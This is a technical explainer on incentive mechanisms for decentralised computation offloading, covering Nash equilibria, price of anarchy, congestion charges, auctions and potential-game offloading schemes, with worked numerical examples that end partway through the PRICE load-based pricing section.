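# Incentive mechanisms for decentralised computation offloading

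## Computation offloading and the gap between private and system goals

Computation offloading means sending a task from the device that needs the result to another machine, which runs the task and returns the answer. For example, a phone that has to recognise a face in a photograph can process the photograph itself or send it to a server. The server may be in a cloud data centre, which can handle almost any amount of work but is often far away, or it may be an edge server, a smaller machine close to the users, such as one at a mobile network's base station. Another phone or vehicle with an idle processor can also run the task. Offloading is called binary when the whole task moves and partial when only some components do, the terms used in *Towards Intelligent Computation Offloading in Dynamic Vehicular Networks* (2026).

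*Applications of Auction and Mechanism Design in Edge Computing* (Qiu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) explains that long transfers to a remote cloud cause delay and congestion, which connected vehicles, telemedicine and augmented reality tolerate badly. Edge servers reduce these problems by processing data closer to users. However, they are smaller than a remote cloud, with limited processors, storage and bandwidth, and many devices may want to use the same server at once.

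*Efficient Multi-User Computation Offloading for Mobile-Edge Cloud Computing* (Chen, Jiao and colleagues, 2015) models a device as choosing between running a task locally and offloading it, based on the time and energy each option takes. A task needs *d* processor cycles and has *b* bits of input. A phone that runs *f* cycles a second finishes it in *d/f* seconds and uses battery energy in proportion to *d*. If the phone offloads the task, it uploads the input at rate *r*, which takes *b/r* seconds and uses battery energy for the radio, then waits while the server computes. The owner sets the weights on time and energy, for example giving energy more weight when the battery is nearly empty or time more weight for a video stream. The phone chooses the option with the lower weighted sum.

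The upload rate can determine whether offloading saves time. Suppose a phone owner cares only about time and has a task that needs one billion cycles and 5 megabits of input. The phone runs one billion cycles a second, so it takes 1 second. A server that gives the phone ten billion cycles a second takes 0.1 seconds, and uploading the input at 10 megabits a second adds 0.5. Offloading therefore saves 0.4 seconds. At half that upload rate, offloading takes 1.1 seconds, and the owner is better off running the task on the phone.

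What can halve the upload rate is other people's phones. In the model of Chen and colleagues, devices that transmit on the same radio channel interfere with one another, and the rate is

*r = w* log₂(1 + *S*/(*N + I*)),

where *w* is the channel's bandwidth, *S* the strength of the phone's own signal at the base station, *N* the background noise and *I* the combined strength of everyone else on the channel. Each new offloader raises *I* for the rest. Crowding continues at the server, where, in the delay model of *Multi-Turn Reasoning LLMs for Task Offloading in Mobile Edge Computing* (2026), a task waits in a queue and then shares the processor with the tasks already there.

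So the best choice for one device depends on what the others do, and its own choice affects their results. An agent here is any device, vehicle, company or program that makes its own offloading decisions to serve its own goal. The system goal is the quantity a designer wants to improve, such as total cost or the number of tasks finished on time. These goals can quickly come into conflict. Gropengießer, Frenz and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *PRICE*, describe independent customers of one small edge node who can each run a task in a heavy, accurate version or a lighter, less accurate one. Each customer picks the version that suits it best. Many pick the heavy one at once, so demand exceeds the node's capacity and everyone waits longer.

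### Why nobody simply assigns the tasks

An operator could try to tell each device where to compute. Chen (2014), in *Decentralized Computation Offloading Game For Mobile Cloud Computing*, points out that such schemes require every user to submit its channel quality and task size to one central entity. The devices also belong to people with different interests, and an owner who would be worse off following the plan can ignore it and compute locally.

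The owners also have reasons to misreport the information they submit. In *Efficient Network Sharing with Asymmetric Constraint Information*, Zhang and Huang (2019) analyse a case with one bandwidth seller and one buyer, where a formula sets the price using the seller's reported capacity. If the seller underreports its capacity, bandwidth looks scarce, which raises the price and the seller's profit but reduces the total benefit to the two of them.

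Truthful load reports can still arrive too late. Tan, Khalili and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Agent Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Making Decentralized Offloading Decisions*, simulated vehicles whose requests go through an admission unit to a nearby site or a remote one. The unit learned the remote site's load only after a delay. With an ordinary load-balancing policy and no adaptation by the vehicles, the remote site cycled between overload and idleness, as one would expect when a dispatcher keeps sending work to a site that looked empty a moment ago.

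Even with perfect, current data, the best assignment can be hard to compute. Chen and colleagues proved that finding the assignment under which the most devices gain from offloading is NP-hard, which means that no known method is guaranteed to solve it quickly as the number of devices grows. Satellite operators face the same obstacles over wider areas and with moving equipment. *Incentive Mechanism Design for Resource Management in Satellite Networks* (Luong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) gives the need for a central controller with complete information as one reason researchers in that field have turned to incentives.

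The alternative is to let each device choose for itself and to design incentives that make the combined outcome acceptable. A case small enough to solve by hand is the easiest way to see how bad the outcome is without incentives.

### Ten devices and one server

Ten devices each have one task and share one edge server. A device that computes locally pays 10, in some unit that combines time and battery. If *n* devices offload, each of them pays *n*, because they slow one another down. The system goal is the lowest total cost over all ten devices, which is

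*n* × *n* + 10 × (10 − *n*).

Suppose each device chooses freely. When *k* others are offloading, a device's cost is *k* + 1 if it joins them and 10 if it stays out. Joining is strictly better as long as eight or fewer others have joined. Once nine have, the tenth device's cost is 10 either way, so the process stops with nine or ten devices on the server. Each of these outcomes is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no device can gain by changing only its own choice.

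| Devices offloading | Cost to each offloader | Total cost for all ten | Cost the last one to join adds for the other offloaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100 | – |
| 4 | 4 | 76 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 75 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 76 | 5 |
| 9 | 9 | 91 | 8 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 9 |

The total is lowest, at 75, when five devices offload. When ten offload, it is 100, the same as if there were no server, because crowding has cancelled the server's whole benefit. Even so, none of the ten can do better by leaving the server.

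The last column shows why. Suppose five devices are offloading and a sixth considers joining. Its own cost would drop from 10 to 6, a saving of 4, but the cost to each of the other five would rise by 1, or 5 in total. That 5 is an external cost, meaning harm that an agent's choice does to others and that the agent does not bear. Each device that joins after the sixth saves less and does more harm.

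The price of anarchy is the ratio between the worst equilibrium and the best possible outcome for the system, which here is 100/75, or 4/3. It uses the worst equilibrium because nothing in the rules makes the devices stop at nine. *Lecture 15* (Sakos, 2025) solves the same game for any number of players, as a choice between a road that slows with traffic and a long road that does not. With *n* players, the total travel time is *n*² or *n*² − *n* + 1 at equilibrium. For even *n*, the optimum is three quarters of *n*², so the ratio is always 4/3.

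That figure depends heavily on the assumption that cost rises linearly with the number of users. For such networks, Sakos gives a price of anarchy of at most 4/3 when the traffic consists of countless tiny users, and at most 5/2 when there are finitely many players, each large enough to affect the others. Real servers have queues, where delay rises faster than linearly as load approaches capacity. Kishor and Niyogi (2026), in *On the Tragedy of the Commons in Heterogeneous Distributed Resource Allocation*, study users who each divide a stream of jobs among servers of different speeds. The average response time at a server that can handle μ jobs a second and receives λ is 1/(μ − λ). For a server with a speed of 10, that is 0.2 seconds at a load of 5, 1 second at 9, and 10 seconds at 9.9. Selfish users in this model put more load on the fast servers than the optimum would and never use more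 servers than it does, so slow machines may sit idle while fast ones are congested. Kishor and Niyogi prove that the price of anarchy has no upper limit under suitable traffic.

### Charging for the harm

In the ten-device example, suppose the operator charges 4.5 for every offload. When *n* devices offload, each has a total cost of *n* + 4.5, compared with 10 for computing locally. If six offload, each has a cost of 10.5, so one of them would do better to compute locally. If only four offload, a fifth can join at a cost of 9.5, which is less than 10. The only equilibrium is therefore five devices offloading, which is also the optimum.

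The operator wants to let in the fifth device, whose external cost is 4, and keep out the sixth, whose external cost is 5. Any charge strictly between 4 and 5, such as 4.5, works. At a charge of exactly 4, six offloaders would also be an equilibrium, and at exactly 5, four would also be one.

*Pricing Networks with Selfish Routing* (Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden, 2003) traces to the economist Arthur Pigou, in 1920, the principle that each user should pay a tax equal to the extra delay it causes the others. Researchers later proved, for road-like networks with very many small users, that such taxes can make the routing with the least total delay an equilibrium. The proof assumes that everyone trades time against money at the same rate, an assumption Cole and colleagues relax. It also assumes that the taxes themselves do not make users worse off, which is reasonable only if the money can be returned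 to them.

The second assumption matters a great deal in this example. The total of 75 leaves out the charges because social welfare, the sum of all agents' benefits minus all their costs, treats payments between parties as cancelling. If the operator keeps the 22.5 it collects, the five offloaders each bear a cost of 9.5 and the other five a cost of 10, for a total of 97.5. The devices are then worse off as a group than in the free-choice equilibrium with nine offloaders, where the total is 91, even though the server is used efficiently. If the operator shares the money equally, each device gets 2.25 back. The offloaders' cost falls to 7.25 and the others' to 7.75, both lower than any device's cost could be under free choice. The refund weakens the incentive slightly, because a device that offloads gets back a tenth of its own charge, but the effective charge of 4.05 still exceeds 4, so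 the only equilibrium still has five offloaders.

A second caution is that charging each client its full marginal effect on total cost does not rule out poor equilibria. *The Fixed-Server Locality Gap of Count–Load Assignment Games* (Li and Ma, 2026) studies this rule for clients with unequal workloads and several servers. The optimum is always an equilibrium, but other equilibria can exist, and some are very poor. If the largest workload is κ times the smallest, the worst-case gap between equilibrium and optimum grows like the square root of κ with one shared server and like κ to the power 3/4 with two, and the exponent approaches 1 as more servers are added. Clients get stuck because improvement would require two or more of them to move together. Li and Ma constructed these worst cases deliberately and do not suggest that they are common, but their complete enumeration of 2,800 small artificial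 games also found inefficient equilibria. The ten devices avoid the problem because they are identical and have only one server.

### When the designer does not know the costs

The charge of 4.5 is a small example of a mechanism, a set of rules that turns agents' messages or choices into payments and an allocation of resources. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), in its background paper for that year's economics prize, similarly describes a mechanism as a rule that assigns an outcome to every collection of messages the participants might send.

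The operator had to know that local computing costs 10 to set the charge at 4.5. If it actually costs 6, the total is lowest, at 51, when three devices offload. With the 4.5 charge, only one device offloads and the total is 55. Free choice would have produced 55 or 60, so the charge achieves little or nothing. The operator might ask the devices what local computing costs them and give the server to those that report the highest figures. Every device that wants a place then has a reason to overstate its cost, for example by claiming 50.

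A mechanism is truthful, or dominant-strategy incentive compatible, if reporting its real value or cost is each agent's best choice whatever the others report. Truthfulness gives the designer correct data, and *From Resource Auction to Service Auction* (2022) notes that it also gives bidders no reason to spend resources working out one another's strategies.

Designers usually also want a mechanism to be individually rational, meaning that no agent ends up worse off by taking part, and budget balanced, meaning that the payments it collects cover the payments it makes, so that nobody has to subsidise it. In offloading, the natural baseline for individual rationality is local computation, because a user who does worse on the server will run the task on its own device instead. *From Resource Auction to Service Auction* defines individual rationality as the condition that no buyer pays more than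 it bid and no seller receives less than it asked. This protects an agent only if its bid reflects what the service is really worth to it, since a buyer who overbids can pay less than its bid and still lose money.

The second-price auction is the simplest mechanism with all three properties. The highest bidder wins and pays the highest losing bid. Suppose one server slot is for sale, worth 8 to device A, 5 to B and 3 to C. If all three bid their real values, A wins, pays 5 and gains 3, while B and C pay nothing.

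No bidder could have done better by lying. A wins and pays 5 with any bid above 5, and would lose its gain of 3 by bidding below 5. B and C could win only by bidding above 8, and would then pay 8, which is 3 more than the slot is worth to B and 5 more than it is worth to C. The same argument holds for other values. A bidder's own bid decides whether it gets the slot, but only the highest rival bid, *p*, decides what it pays. A bidder wants to win if it values the slot at more than *p* and to lose if it values the slot at less, and an honest bid achieves this without the bidder knowing *p*. Honest bidding is no longer the best strategy when winners pay their own bids, because A would then try to guess B's bid and offer slightly more.

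Truthful bidders cannot lose money, so the auction is individually rational. The seller collects 5 and pays out nothing. The slot goes to the device that values it most, which maximises social welfare. The price is again an external cost, because B loses 5 when A is present. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism applies the same rule to larger allocations.

Zhang and Huang cite a general result that, for sharing problems like theirs, no one-shot mechanism in which truth-telling is always best can guarantee the greatest total benefit, individual rationality and a balanced budget at once. The auction above avoids this conflict because the slot's owner has no private cost to report.

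### Two meanings of "incentive compatible"

Writers on offloading use "incentive compatible" for two different guarantees, so readers can mistake a weak result for a strong one. The term goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz in 1972, whose idea was broad enough to cover both. According to *Incentive Compatibility* (1989), he meant mechanisms whose participants would not find it advantageous to violate the rules.

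Chen, in the 2014 paper, and Chen and colleagues, a year later, use "incentive compatible" to describe an equilibrium. Their devices don't report values to anyone. The mechanisms are incentive compatible because, once the system has settled, "no mobile user has the incentive to deviate unilaterally". The crowded server with all ten devices on it is also incentive compatible in this sense.

In the other usage, incentive compatibility concerns lying. The Academy's paper, in a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Leonid Hurwicz, Nobel Laureate* (2007), defines an incentive-compatible mechanism as one where truthful reporting is a dominant strategy, meaning the best course whatever the others do. Recent auction papers often follow this definition. For example, *Look One Step Ahead* (2026), which presents a design for trading edge services, includes a theorem under the heading "Truthfulness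 (Incentive Compatibility)" that reporting real values and costs is a dominant strategy.

A system can have a Nash equilibrium without being incentive-compatible, because bids can be stable without being honest. Tan and colleagues write that their auction, with its budget limits and its costs for waiting and for losing, is "no longer incentive-compatible", but they prove that it has Nash equilibria. In the pay-your-bid auction, for example, if A, B and C know one another's values, A can settle on a bid just above 5 for a slot worth 8 to it, and no bidder gains by changing its bid.

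Truthfulness is the stronger guarantee, because an agent needs to know only its own value to choose its best action. Agents get no guarantee from an equilibrium until they reach it, and Zhang and Huang, who separate "Nash mechanisms" from "dominant-strategy" ones, stress that reaching it requires a procedure that converges. They still prefer Nash mechanisms for their problem, partly because a truthful mechanism would need each agent to report its entire benefit function. The following sections state which sense of "incentive compatible" applies wherever the phrase appears, and use "truthful" only for reports.

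## Devices that choose for themselves, with no payments

The design with the fewest rules uses no payments. Each device picks the option with the lowest overhead for itself, measured as a weighted sum of time and energy, and the rules only determine which devices may change their choice and when. Chen and colleagues developed this design for phones that share several radio channels to one base station. They judge the outcome by the number of phones that gain from offloading, which should be high, and the total overhead of all the phones, which should be low.

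### When offloading pays

Each phone either computes locally or uploads its task on one of *M* channels. The upload rate is again *r = w* log₂(1 + *S*/(*N + I*)), and only phones on the same channel add to the interference *I*. With weights λₜ on time and λₑ on energy, the two options cost

local: λₜ(*d/f*) + λₑγ*d*

cloud: λₜ(*b/r + d/F*) + λₑ(*qb/r + L*).

Here γ is the energy the phone uses per processor cycle, *F* the server's speed, *q* the transmission power, and *L* the energy the phone spends holding the channel open after the upload. The model leaves out the time to send the answer back, because in tasks such as face recognition the answer is much smaller than the input.

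Other phones affect only *r*, so each phone can reduce the comparison to a single number. Setting the two costs equal gives the lowest rate, *r₀*, at which offloading pays. Inverting the rate formula then gives the most interference the phone can tolerate:

*T = S*/(2^(*r₀/w*) − 1) − *N*.

The phone gains from offloading when *I* is at most *T*. For example, the owner from the previous section cares only about time. The task takes 1 second on the phone or 0.1 seconds on the server, and offloading it means uploading 5 megabits. Offloading is worthwhile if the upload takes at most 0.9 seconds, so *r₀* is about 5.6 megabits a second. On a channel 10 megahertz wide, with little noise, *T* is about 2.1 times the phone's own signal. The phone therefore gains from offloading if it shares the channel with two other phones of equal signal strength, but not with three.

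The same reasoning applies to Wi-Fi, where phones take turns on a channel instead of transmitting at the same time. Chen and colleagues give each phone a weight that sets its share of the channel. They replace signal strengths with these weights and get the same kind of threshold. Everything below about the game also applies to Wi-Fi.

### Why a planner cannot simply compute the best assignment

Finding the assignment under which the most phones gain is NP-hard because it includes, as a special case, the NP-hard problem of packing as many items as possible into a fixed number of equal bins. In this case, *T + S* equals the same number, *C*, for every phone. Each channel is a bin of size *C*, and each phone is an item whose size is its signal strength *S*. A phone gains when the others' signals on its channel add up to at most *T*, that is, when all the signals there, including its own, add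 up to at most *C*. A method that always found the largest set of gaining phones would therefore also solve the packing problem.

This argument covers only the number of phones that gain. Chen and colleagues claim that minimising total overhead is NP-hard because it involves searching a large set of discrete combinations. That does not prove the claim, since many problems of that form have fast solutions.

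An equilibrium is easier to find when there is only one channel. In the 2014 predecessor, Chen showed that if all signals on the channel arrive equally strong, one can find an equilibrium by admitting phones in order from most to least tolerant of interference. If four phones can tolerate 5, 4, 3 and 2 interfering signals, the first three offload. The fourth does not, because it would face 3 interfering signals and can tolerate only 2.

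### Why selfish moves come to a stop

For the general case, Chen and colleagues show that the phones are playing a potential game, a game in which one function falls whenever any player improves its own position. Their function is

Φ = (sum of *SᵢSⱼ* over all pairs of phones on the same channel) + (sum of *SᵢTᵢ* over all phones computing locally).

A phone can improve its position in three ways, and the potential falls each time:

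| The phone's move | It gains only if | Change in Φ |
|---|---|---|
| From one channel to another | new *I* < old *I* | *S* × (new *I* − old *I*) |
| From local computing to a channel | new *I* < *T* | *S* × (new *I* − *T*) |
| From a channel to local computing | old *I* > *T* | *S* × (*T* − old *I*) |

The last column follows from the definition. When a phone joins a channel, it forms a pair with every phone already there, and those pairs add its own signal times the interference it receives. Leaving a channel removes the same kind of term, and computing locally adds *S* × *T*. In every row, the change is negative when the condition for a gain holds.

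Φ falls with each selfish move, so no combination of choices can occur twice. Since the number of combinations is finite, the moves must end, and they can end only at a Nash equilibrium. At that equilibrium, no phone that offloads does worse than it would by computing locally, since otherwise it would switch.

The potential is not the total cost, though, so a low potential need not mean a good outcome. For the ten devices of the previous section, the potential is lowest when nine or ten use the server, but the total cost is lowest when five do. Later papers sometimes overlook this difference. *NOMA-Assisted Multi-BS MEC Networks for Delay-Sensitive and Computation-Intensive IoT Applications* (2026) treats the equilibrium of its potential game as Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody can do better without someone else doing worse, but an equilibrium of a potential game need not be. When all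 ten devices use the server, each has a cost of 10. Moving five of them back to local computation would halve the cost of the other five without raising anyone's.

### The procedure, slot by slot

The algorithm runs before any task does. All phones start with local computing as their plan, and time proceeds in short slots.

1. Each phone that currently plans to offload sends a pilot, a brief test signal, on its chosen channel.
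2. The base station measures the total power it receives on each channel and sends these totals to all phones. A phone subtracts its own signal from the total on its own channel to find the interference there.
3. Each phone works out its cheapest option. If that beats its current plan, the phone sends a request to update.
4. The cloud picks one of the requesting phones at random and permits it to change. All the others keep their plans.
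5. When a slot passes without requests, the cloud announces the end, and the phones carry out their plans.

The phones never reveal their task sizes, processor speeds or weights. In Chen's 2014 version, all the phones start by offloading, and they also decide among themselves which one changes next. Each phone with a change to make waits for a random time. The first whose timer runs out makes its change and notifies the others, which make no change on that turn.

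The order in which devices move can matter. For example, suppose phones A, B, C and D share two channels and each has a signal of strength 1. A tolerates interference of 2.5, B 1.5, and C and D 0.5 each.

| Slot | Change | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Local | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | A, B, C, D | 5.0 |
| 1 | C offloads | C | – | A, B, D | 4.5 |
| 2 | A offloads | C | A | B, D | 2.0 |
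| 3 | B joins A | C | A, B | D | 1.5 |

The process stops here with three phones offloading, the most that can gain from it. But in slot 3 the channels were equally good for B. If B had joined C's channel instead, C would have met too much interference to gain from offloading and gone back to local computing. The process would then have stopped at an equilibrium with a lower potential, 1.0, and only A and B offloading.

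### How long it takes

Chen and colleagues bound the number of slots by

(*S*max² / 2*S*min) × *n*² + (*S*max*T*max / *S*min) × *n*,

for *n* phones whose signals and tolerances are non-negative whole numbers. The subscripts mark the largest and smallest values among the phones. The reasoning is short. The potential starts no higher than ½*S*max²*n*² + *S*max*T*max*n*, it cannot drop below zero, and with whole numbers each move lowers it by at least *S*min.

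They describe these conditions as mild, but the bound is weak when phones are at different distances from the base station. In their simulations signal strength falls with the fourth power of distance, so the signal from a phone 5 metres away is 10,000 times as strong as the signal from one 50 metres away. With the weakest signal as the unit and 30 phones, the first term of the bound alone is 45 billion slots. Chen and colleagues put a slot at around 70 microseconds, so the bound is more than a month.

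The evidence for speed in practice comes from simulations, in which the average number of slots grew almost linearly with the number of phones. A slot of seventy microseconds seems optimistic, since pilots, measurements, requests and a permission must follow one another within it. But even at a millisecond each, 50 updates would take 50 milliseconds, while a typical mobile gaming task takes several hundred.

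### How good the stopping point is

For the number of phones that gain, higher is better, so here the price of anarchy is at most 1:

1 ≥ PoA ≥ ⌊*T*min/*S*max⌋ / (⌊*T*max/*S*min⌋ + 1),

where the brackets mean rounding down. (The theorem as printed rounds up in the denominator, but its proof supports the slightly stronger form given here.) The numerator is a floor on how many phones each channel holds at an equilibrium that leaves someone out, because the excluded phone must find every channel too noisy. The denominator is a ceiling on how many phones can share a channel and all gain.

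The bound is informative when signals and tolerances vary little. For the four phones above, it gives 0/3, which is uninformative, while the true ratio is 2/3.

For total overhead, lower is better and the ratio is at least 1:

1 ≤ PoA ≤ Σ min(*Kᵢ*, *Cᵢ*⁺) / Σ min(*Kᵢ*, *Cᵢ*⁻).

*Kᵢ* is phone *i*'s cost of local computing, and *Cᵢ*⁻ is its cost of offloading on an empty channel. *Cᵢ*⁺ is its cost of offloading when the interference equals the combined signal of all other phones divided by *M*, the number of channels. At equilibrium, no offloading phone has more interference than that, because it would switch to a channel at or below the average, and there is always at least one. More channels therefore tighten the bound, as does a lower cost of local computing.

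Chen and colleagues then simulated a cell with a range of 50 metres, 5 channels of 5 megahertz and between 15 and 50 phones, repeating each setting 100 times. Every phone had a face recognition task with 5,000 kilobytes of input and a billion cycles of work. Phones ran at 0.5 to 1 billion cycles a second, and the cloud provided 10 billion cycles a second to each phone that offloaded its task. The simulation randomly assigned each owner to care only about time, only about energy, or equally about both.

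| Compared with | Phones that gain | Total overhead |
|---|---|---|
| A near-optimal central search | at most 12% fewer | at most 14% higher |
| Every phone computing locally | – | up to 68% lower |
| Every phone offloading on a random channel | up to 30% more | up to 55% lower |

The 55% is less certain than the rest because the sentence that reports the overhead savings also includes a third figure, 51%, with no stated comparison.

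The comparison with the central search is the most informative, because no one would sensibly use the other two policies. The search uses a randomised method that usually finds good solutions but does not guarantee the best, so the true loss could be somewhat larger. The figures are also averages over the equilibria the algorithm reached, while the price of anarchy is defined by the worst equilibrium.

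With these settings, even the slowest phone needs a signal about 17 times as strong as the noise and interference combined to gain from offloading, if its owner cares only about time. Two such phones can't both have that on one channel, so at most five can gain at once, however many there are. The remaining savings must come from owners who put some weight on energy.

The 2014 study, with one channel and inputs of 420 kilobytes, found similar results. The mechanism's total cost was less than 10% above the optimum, up to 33% below all-local computing and up to 38% below all-cloud computing. Chen also counted at least 89% fewer control messages than a central scheme would need. But Chen assumed that a phone communicates only when it changes its decision, while in the mechanism as described every offloading phone sends a pilot in every slot, so the real saving is probably smaller.

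### What the result depends on

The proof requires phones to move one at a time. Suppose two phones that each tolerate interference of 0.5 detect the same empty channel. If both join at once, both find it too noisy and leave, then detect that it is empty and return. So the phones make their own decisions, but something has to coordinate the order in which they move.

Current designs often give a controller a larger role. *Modality-Tailored Age of Information for Multimodal Data in Edge Computing Systems* (2026) computes every device's best response in each round and applies one of them. In *Semantic-Aware Update Admission and Adaptive Byzantine Redundancy for Secure Computation Offloading* (2026), a controller goes through the users one at a time and stops after a full pass without changes. All users in that design share one cost function, so the game serves as a search method for a central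 planner and no longer models users with separate interests.

Devices can avoid the queue by learning. Luong and colleagues describe a design for devices that offload to drones or low-orbit satellites, in which each device learns from its own results and the devices reach an equilibrium without exchanging any information. However, the computation takes longer before the choices settle.

The scheme depends on honest pilots as much as on turn-taking, and Chen and colleagues do not discuss false ones. In the four-phone example, D ends up computing locally. If D instead sent a pilot of strength 3 on an empty channel, none of the other three phones would join that channel, and D could then upload there without interference. The base station measures only the total power on each channel, so it can't tell which phone sent the strong pilot. The equilibrium doesn't prevent this, because it rules out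 gains from switching channels but not gains from faking a signal.

Chen and colleagues also assume that the same phones stay throughout a round of several hundred milliseconds. This simplification seems fairly harmless if phones arrive and leave less often than rounds occur, since the remaining phones can start again from their current choices.

The proof also assumes, less obviously, that a phone's signal is equally good on every channel, as Jošilo and Dán (2019) point out in *Wireless and Computing Resource Allocation for Selfish Computation Offloading in Edge Computing*. Otherwise, a phone might rationally move to a noisier channel on which its own signal is stronger, and the first row of the proof would fail.

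### When the server is limited too

Chen and colleagues rely most heavily on the assumption that the cloud has ample capacity. They give each phone a fixed server speed by contract, however many others offload. This may suit a large data centre, but not the small edge servers that motivate much of the field.

*Selfish Computation Offloading for Mobile Cloud Computing in Dense Wireless Networks* (Jošilo and Dán, 2016) compares two ways of allocating server capacity. Phones choose among several access points, each of which divides its bandwidth equally among its users. If every phone that offloads gets the same server speed regardless of load, a potential function exists, so phones that switch whenever it benefits them eventually stop switching. If the offloading phones split a fixed server capacity equally, the switching can cycle.

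Their example has five phones, *a* to *e*, and three access points. The table works through it with illustrative numbers that meet their conditions. Access point 2 has a bandwidth of 1, and the other two have a bandwidth of 0.8. A phone's cost of offloading is *u* × (number of phones on its access point ÷ the access point's bandwidth) + *v* × (number of phones on the server), where *u* and *v* depend on the phone. For *b*, *u* is 4 and *v* is 1; for *c*, *u* is 2 and *v* is 1; for *d* and *e*, *u* is 1 and *v* is 3. The cost of computing locally is 10.5 for *b*, 12 for *d* and 16 for *e*. At the start, *a* and *c* use access point 1, *b* uses access point 2, and *d* and *e* compute locally.

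| Step | Move | Mover's cost before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *c* goes from point 1 to point 2 | 8 | 7 |
| 2 | *b*, now sharing point 2, computes locally | 11 | 10.5 |
| 3 | *d* offloads through point 2 | 12 | 11 |
| 4 | *e* offloads through point 2 | 16 | 15 |
| 5 | *c* returns to point 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 6 | *b* offloads through point 3 | 10.5 | 10 |
| 7 | *e* finds the server crowded and computes locally | 17 | 16 |
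| 8 | *d* does the same | 13 | 12 |
| 9 | *b* goes from point 3 to the empty point 2 | 8 | 7 |

After step 9, every device is back at its starting choice. The potential function would have to fall at every improvement, even when the mover had a better option than the one it took, and it cannot fall nine times and return to its starting value.

The cause is that phones weigh the two shared resources differently. With one resource, dividing each phone's cost by the size of its own task puts all phones on the same scale. Here *b* is affected most by a busy access point, while *d* and *e* are affected most by a busy server, so no single rescaling fits all of them. Jošilo (2020) confirms this in the thesis *Task Placement and Resource Allocation in Edge Computing Systems* by showing that the moves always stop if all owners care only about energy, which server delay doesn't affect.

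An equilibrium still exists with limited capacity, but the phones need a stricter procedure to find it. Jošilo and Dán admit phones one at a time. Each new phone chooses its best option, and the others then adjust in a prescribed order. Among those that want to stop offloading, for instance, the phone whose offloading cost is highest relative to its local cost goes first. The number of steps grows roughly with the square of the number of phones. If a phone leaves, the rest can reach a new equilibrium in finitely many steps.

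In simulations with three access points, few enough to compute the true optimum, the total cost at equilibrium stayed close to optimal. The gap arose because too many phones offloaded, as in the ten-device example. The thesis also proves that the price of anarchy is at most 5/2, but only when the phones are identical and the server delay rises linearly with the number of phones offloading.

### When the operator decides how to divide capacity

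In the models so far, servers and access points split their capacity equally. In the 2019 paper, Jošilo and Dán let the operator choose the split. The system goal is to minimise the total completion time over all devices. The operator announces its rule in advance, the devices choose where to compute, and the operator then divides each resource according to the rule.

A server minimises the total time its tasks take by giving each a share in proportion to the square root of its work. Suppose two tasks need 1 and 4 units of work on a server that does one unit a second. With equal shares they take 2 and 8 seconds, a total of 10. With shares in proportion to work they take 5 seconds each, again a total of 10. The square roots are 1 and 2, so the rule gives shares of one third and two thirds, and the tasks take 3 and 6 seconds, a total of 9. The same rule applies to access points, with work replaced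 by the time each upload would take on an otherwise idle link.

Under equal sharing, a small task delays a large one far more than the large one delays it. Under the square-root rule, each of two tasks delays the other by the same amount, 2 seconds in this example. This symmetry restores the potential function, even with several servers and access points and signals that differ between links. Each selfish move lowers the potential by exactly what the device saves, so the moves always stop.

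It also gives a firm limit on the loss. At equilibrium, no device would gain by switching to the place it has in the best arrangement. Adding up these conditions over all devices shows that the ratio *x* between the equilibrium's total cost and the optimum satisfies *x* ≤ √*x* + 1, and hence

*x* ≤ (3 + √5)/2 ≈ 2.62.

Unlike the bounds of Chen and colleagues, this one doesn't weaken when devices or links are very unequal.

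Jošilo and Dán simulated up to about 50 devices in a square kilometre with five access points, averaging results over 1,000 runs. The baseline sent each device through its fastest link to the nearest server and split capacity equally. The square-root rule combined with equilibrium choices cut completion times by up to half. With a single server and more than ten devices, the square-root rule with the baseline's simple choices did better than equal sharing with equilibrium choices, so how the operator divided capacity mattered more than how the devices chose.

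However, the operator now has to know how large each task is, which Chen and colleagues' phones could keep private. If the small task above claimed to need 4 units of work, it would get half the server and finish in 2 seconds instead of 3, while the large one would take 8 instead of 6, bringing the total back to 10. The operator can see how much data arrives and estimate the work from that, as the model does on average, but a device can pad its input and has no reason not to, since it pays nothing for a larger share.

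## A price that rises with load

Under the previous section's square-root rule, a device could overstate the size of its task to get a larger share of the server for free. A provider can instead charge for the share and raise the price as the server fills up. Gropengießer and colleagues designed PRICE this way for the small edge node of the first section, where customers all choose the heavy version of a task at once. The goal is to complete as many tasks as possible on limited hardware, and the provider also wants revenue.

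### How the node prices a task

The agents are the node's customers, each with a program that submits tasks. For every task, the program sends a list of versions, such as five object detection models ranging from fast and rough to slow and accurate. Each entry gives the processor cores and memory the version needs and a bid, which is the most the customer will pay for it. Customers do not see the current price or one another's bids.

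The node handles requests one at a time.

1. It discards the versions that don't fit into its free capacity.
2. It calculates a price for each remaining version and discards those whose bid is below the price.
3. Of the versions that are left, it runs the one with the highest load-based price and charges the customer the price, not the bid.
4. If no version is left, it rejects the task immediately. There is no queue, so the customer must be ready to run the task on its own device or send it elsewhere.

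The price of a version is

*P = C* + Σᵢ ∫ *mᵢ*(*x*) d*x*, with each integral running from *uᵢ* to *uᵢ + Rᵢ*.

*C* is the fixed cost of handling the request. The sum covers each resource *i*, such as processor and memory. *uᵢ* is the fraction of capacity already in use, and *Rᵢ* is the fraction the version needs. The marginal cost *mᵢ*(*x*) is the price of the next small slice when *x* is in use, and it rises with *x*. The integral adds up the prices of the slices the version would occupy. The load-based price in step 3 is *P* without *C*.

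The simplest marginal cost is a straight line, *m*(*x*) = *ax*. The provider sets the slope by deciding what a customer would pay for the whole machine when it is idle. If that amount is *K*, then *a* = 2*K*, and the load-based price for one resource is

*K* × ((*u + R*)² − *u*²).

*K* doesn't limit the unit price, although Gropengießer and colleagues call it a cap. With a linear price curve, the last slice of a nearly full machine costs twice as much as the average slice, and with a cubic curve it costs four times as much.

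Suppose *K* is 100, only the processor matters and *C* is zero. A customer has a light, a medium and a heavy version of a task, which need 5%, 10% and 20% of the processor. For each version, it bids 56 times the square root of that share, which gives 12.5, 17.7 and 25.

| Processor in use | Price of light (bid 12.5) | Price of medium (bid 17.7) | Price of heavy (bid 25) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
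| 0% | 0.25 | 1 | 4 | heavy runs for 4 |
| 50% | 5.25 | 11 | 24 | heavy runs for 24 |
| 80% | 8.25 | 17 | 36 | medium runs for 17 |
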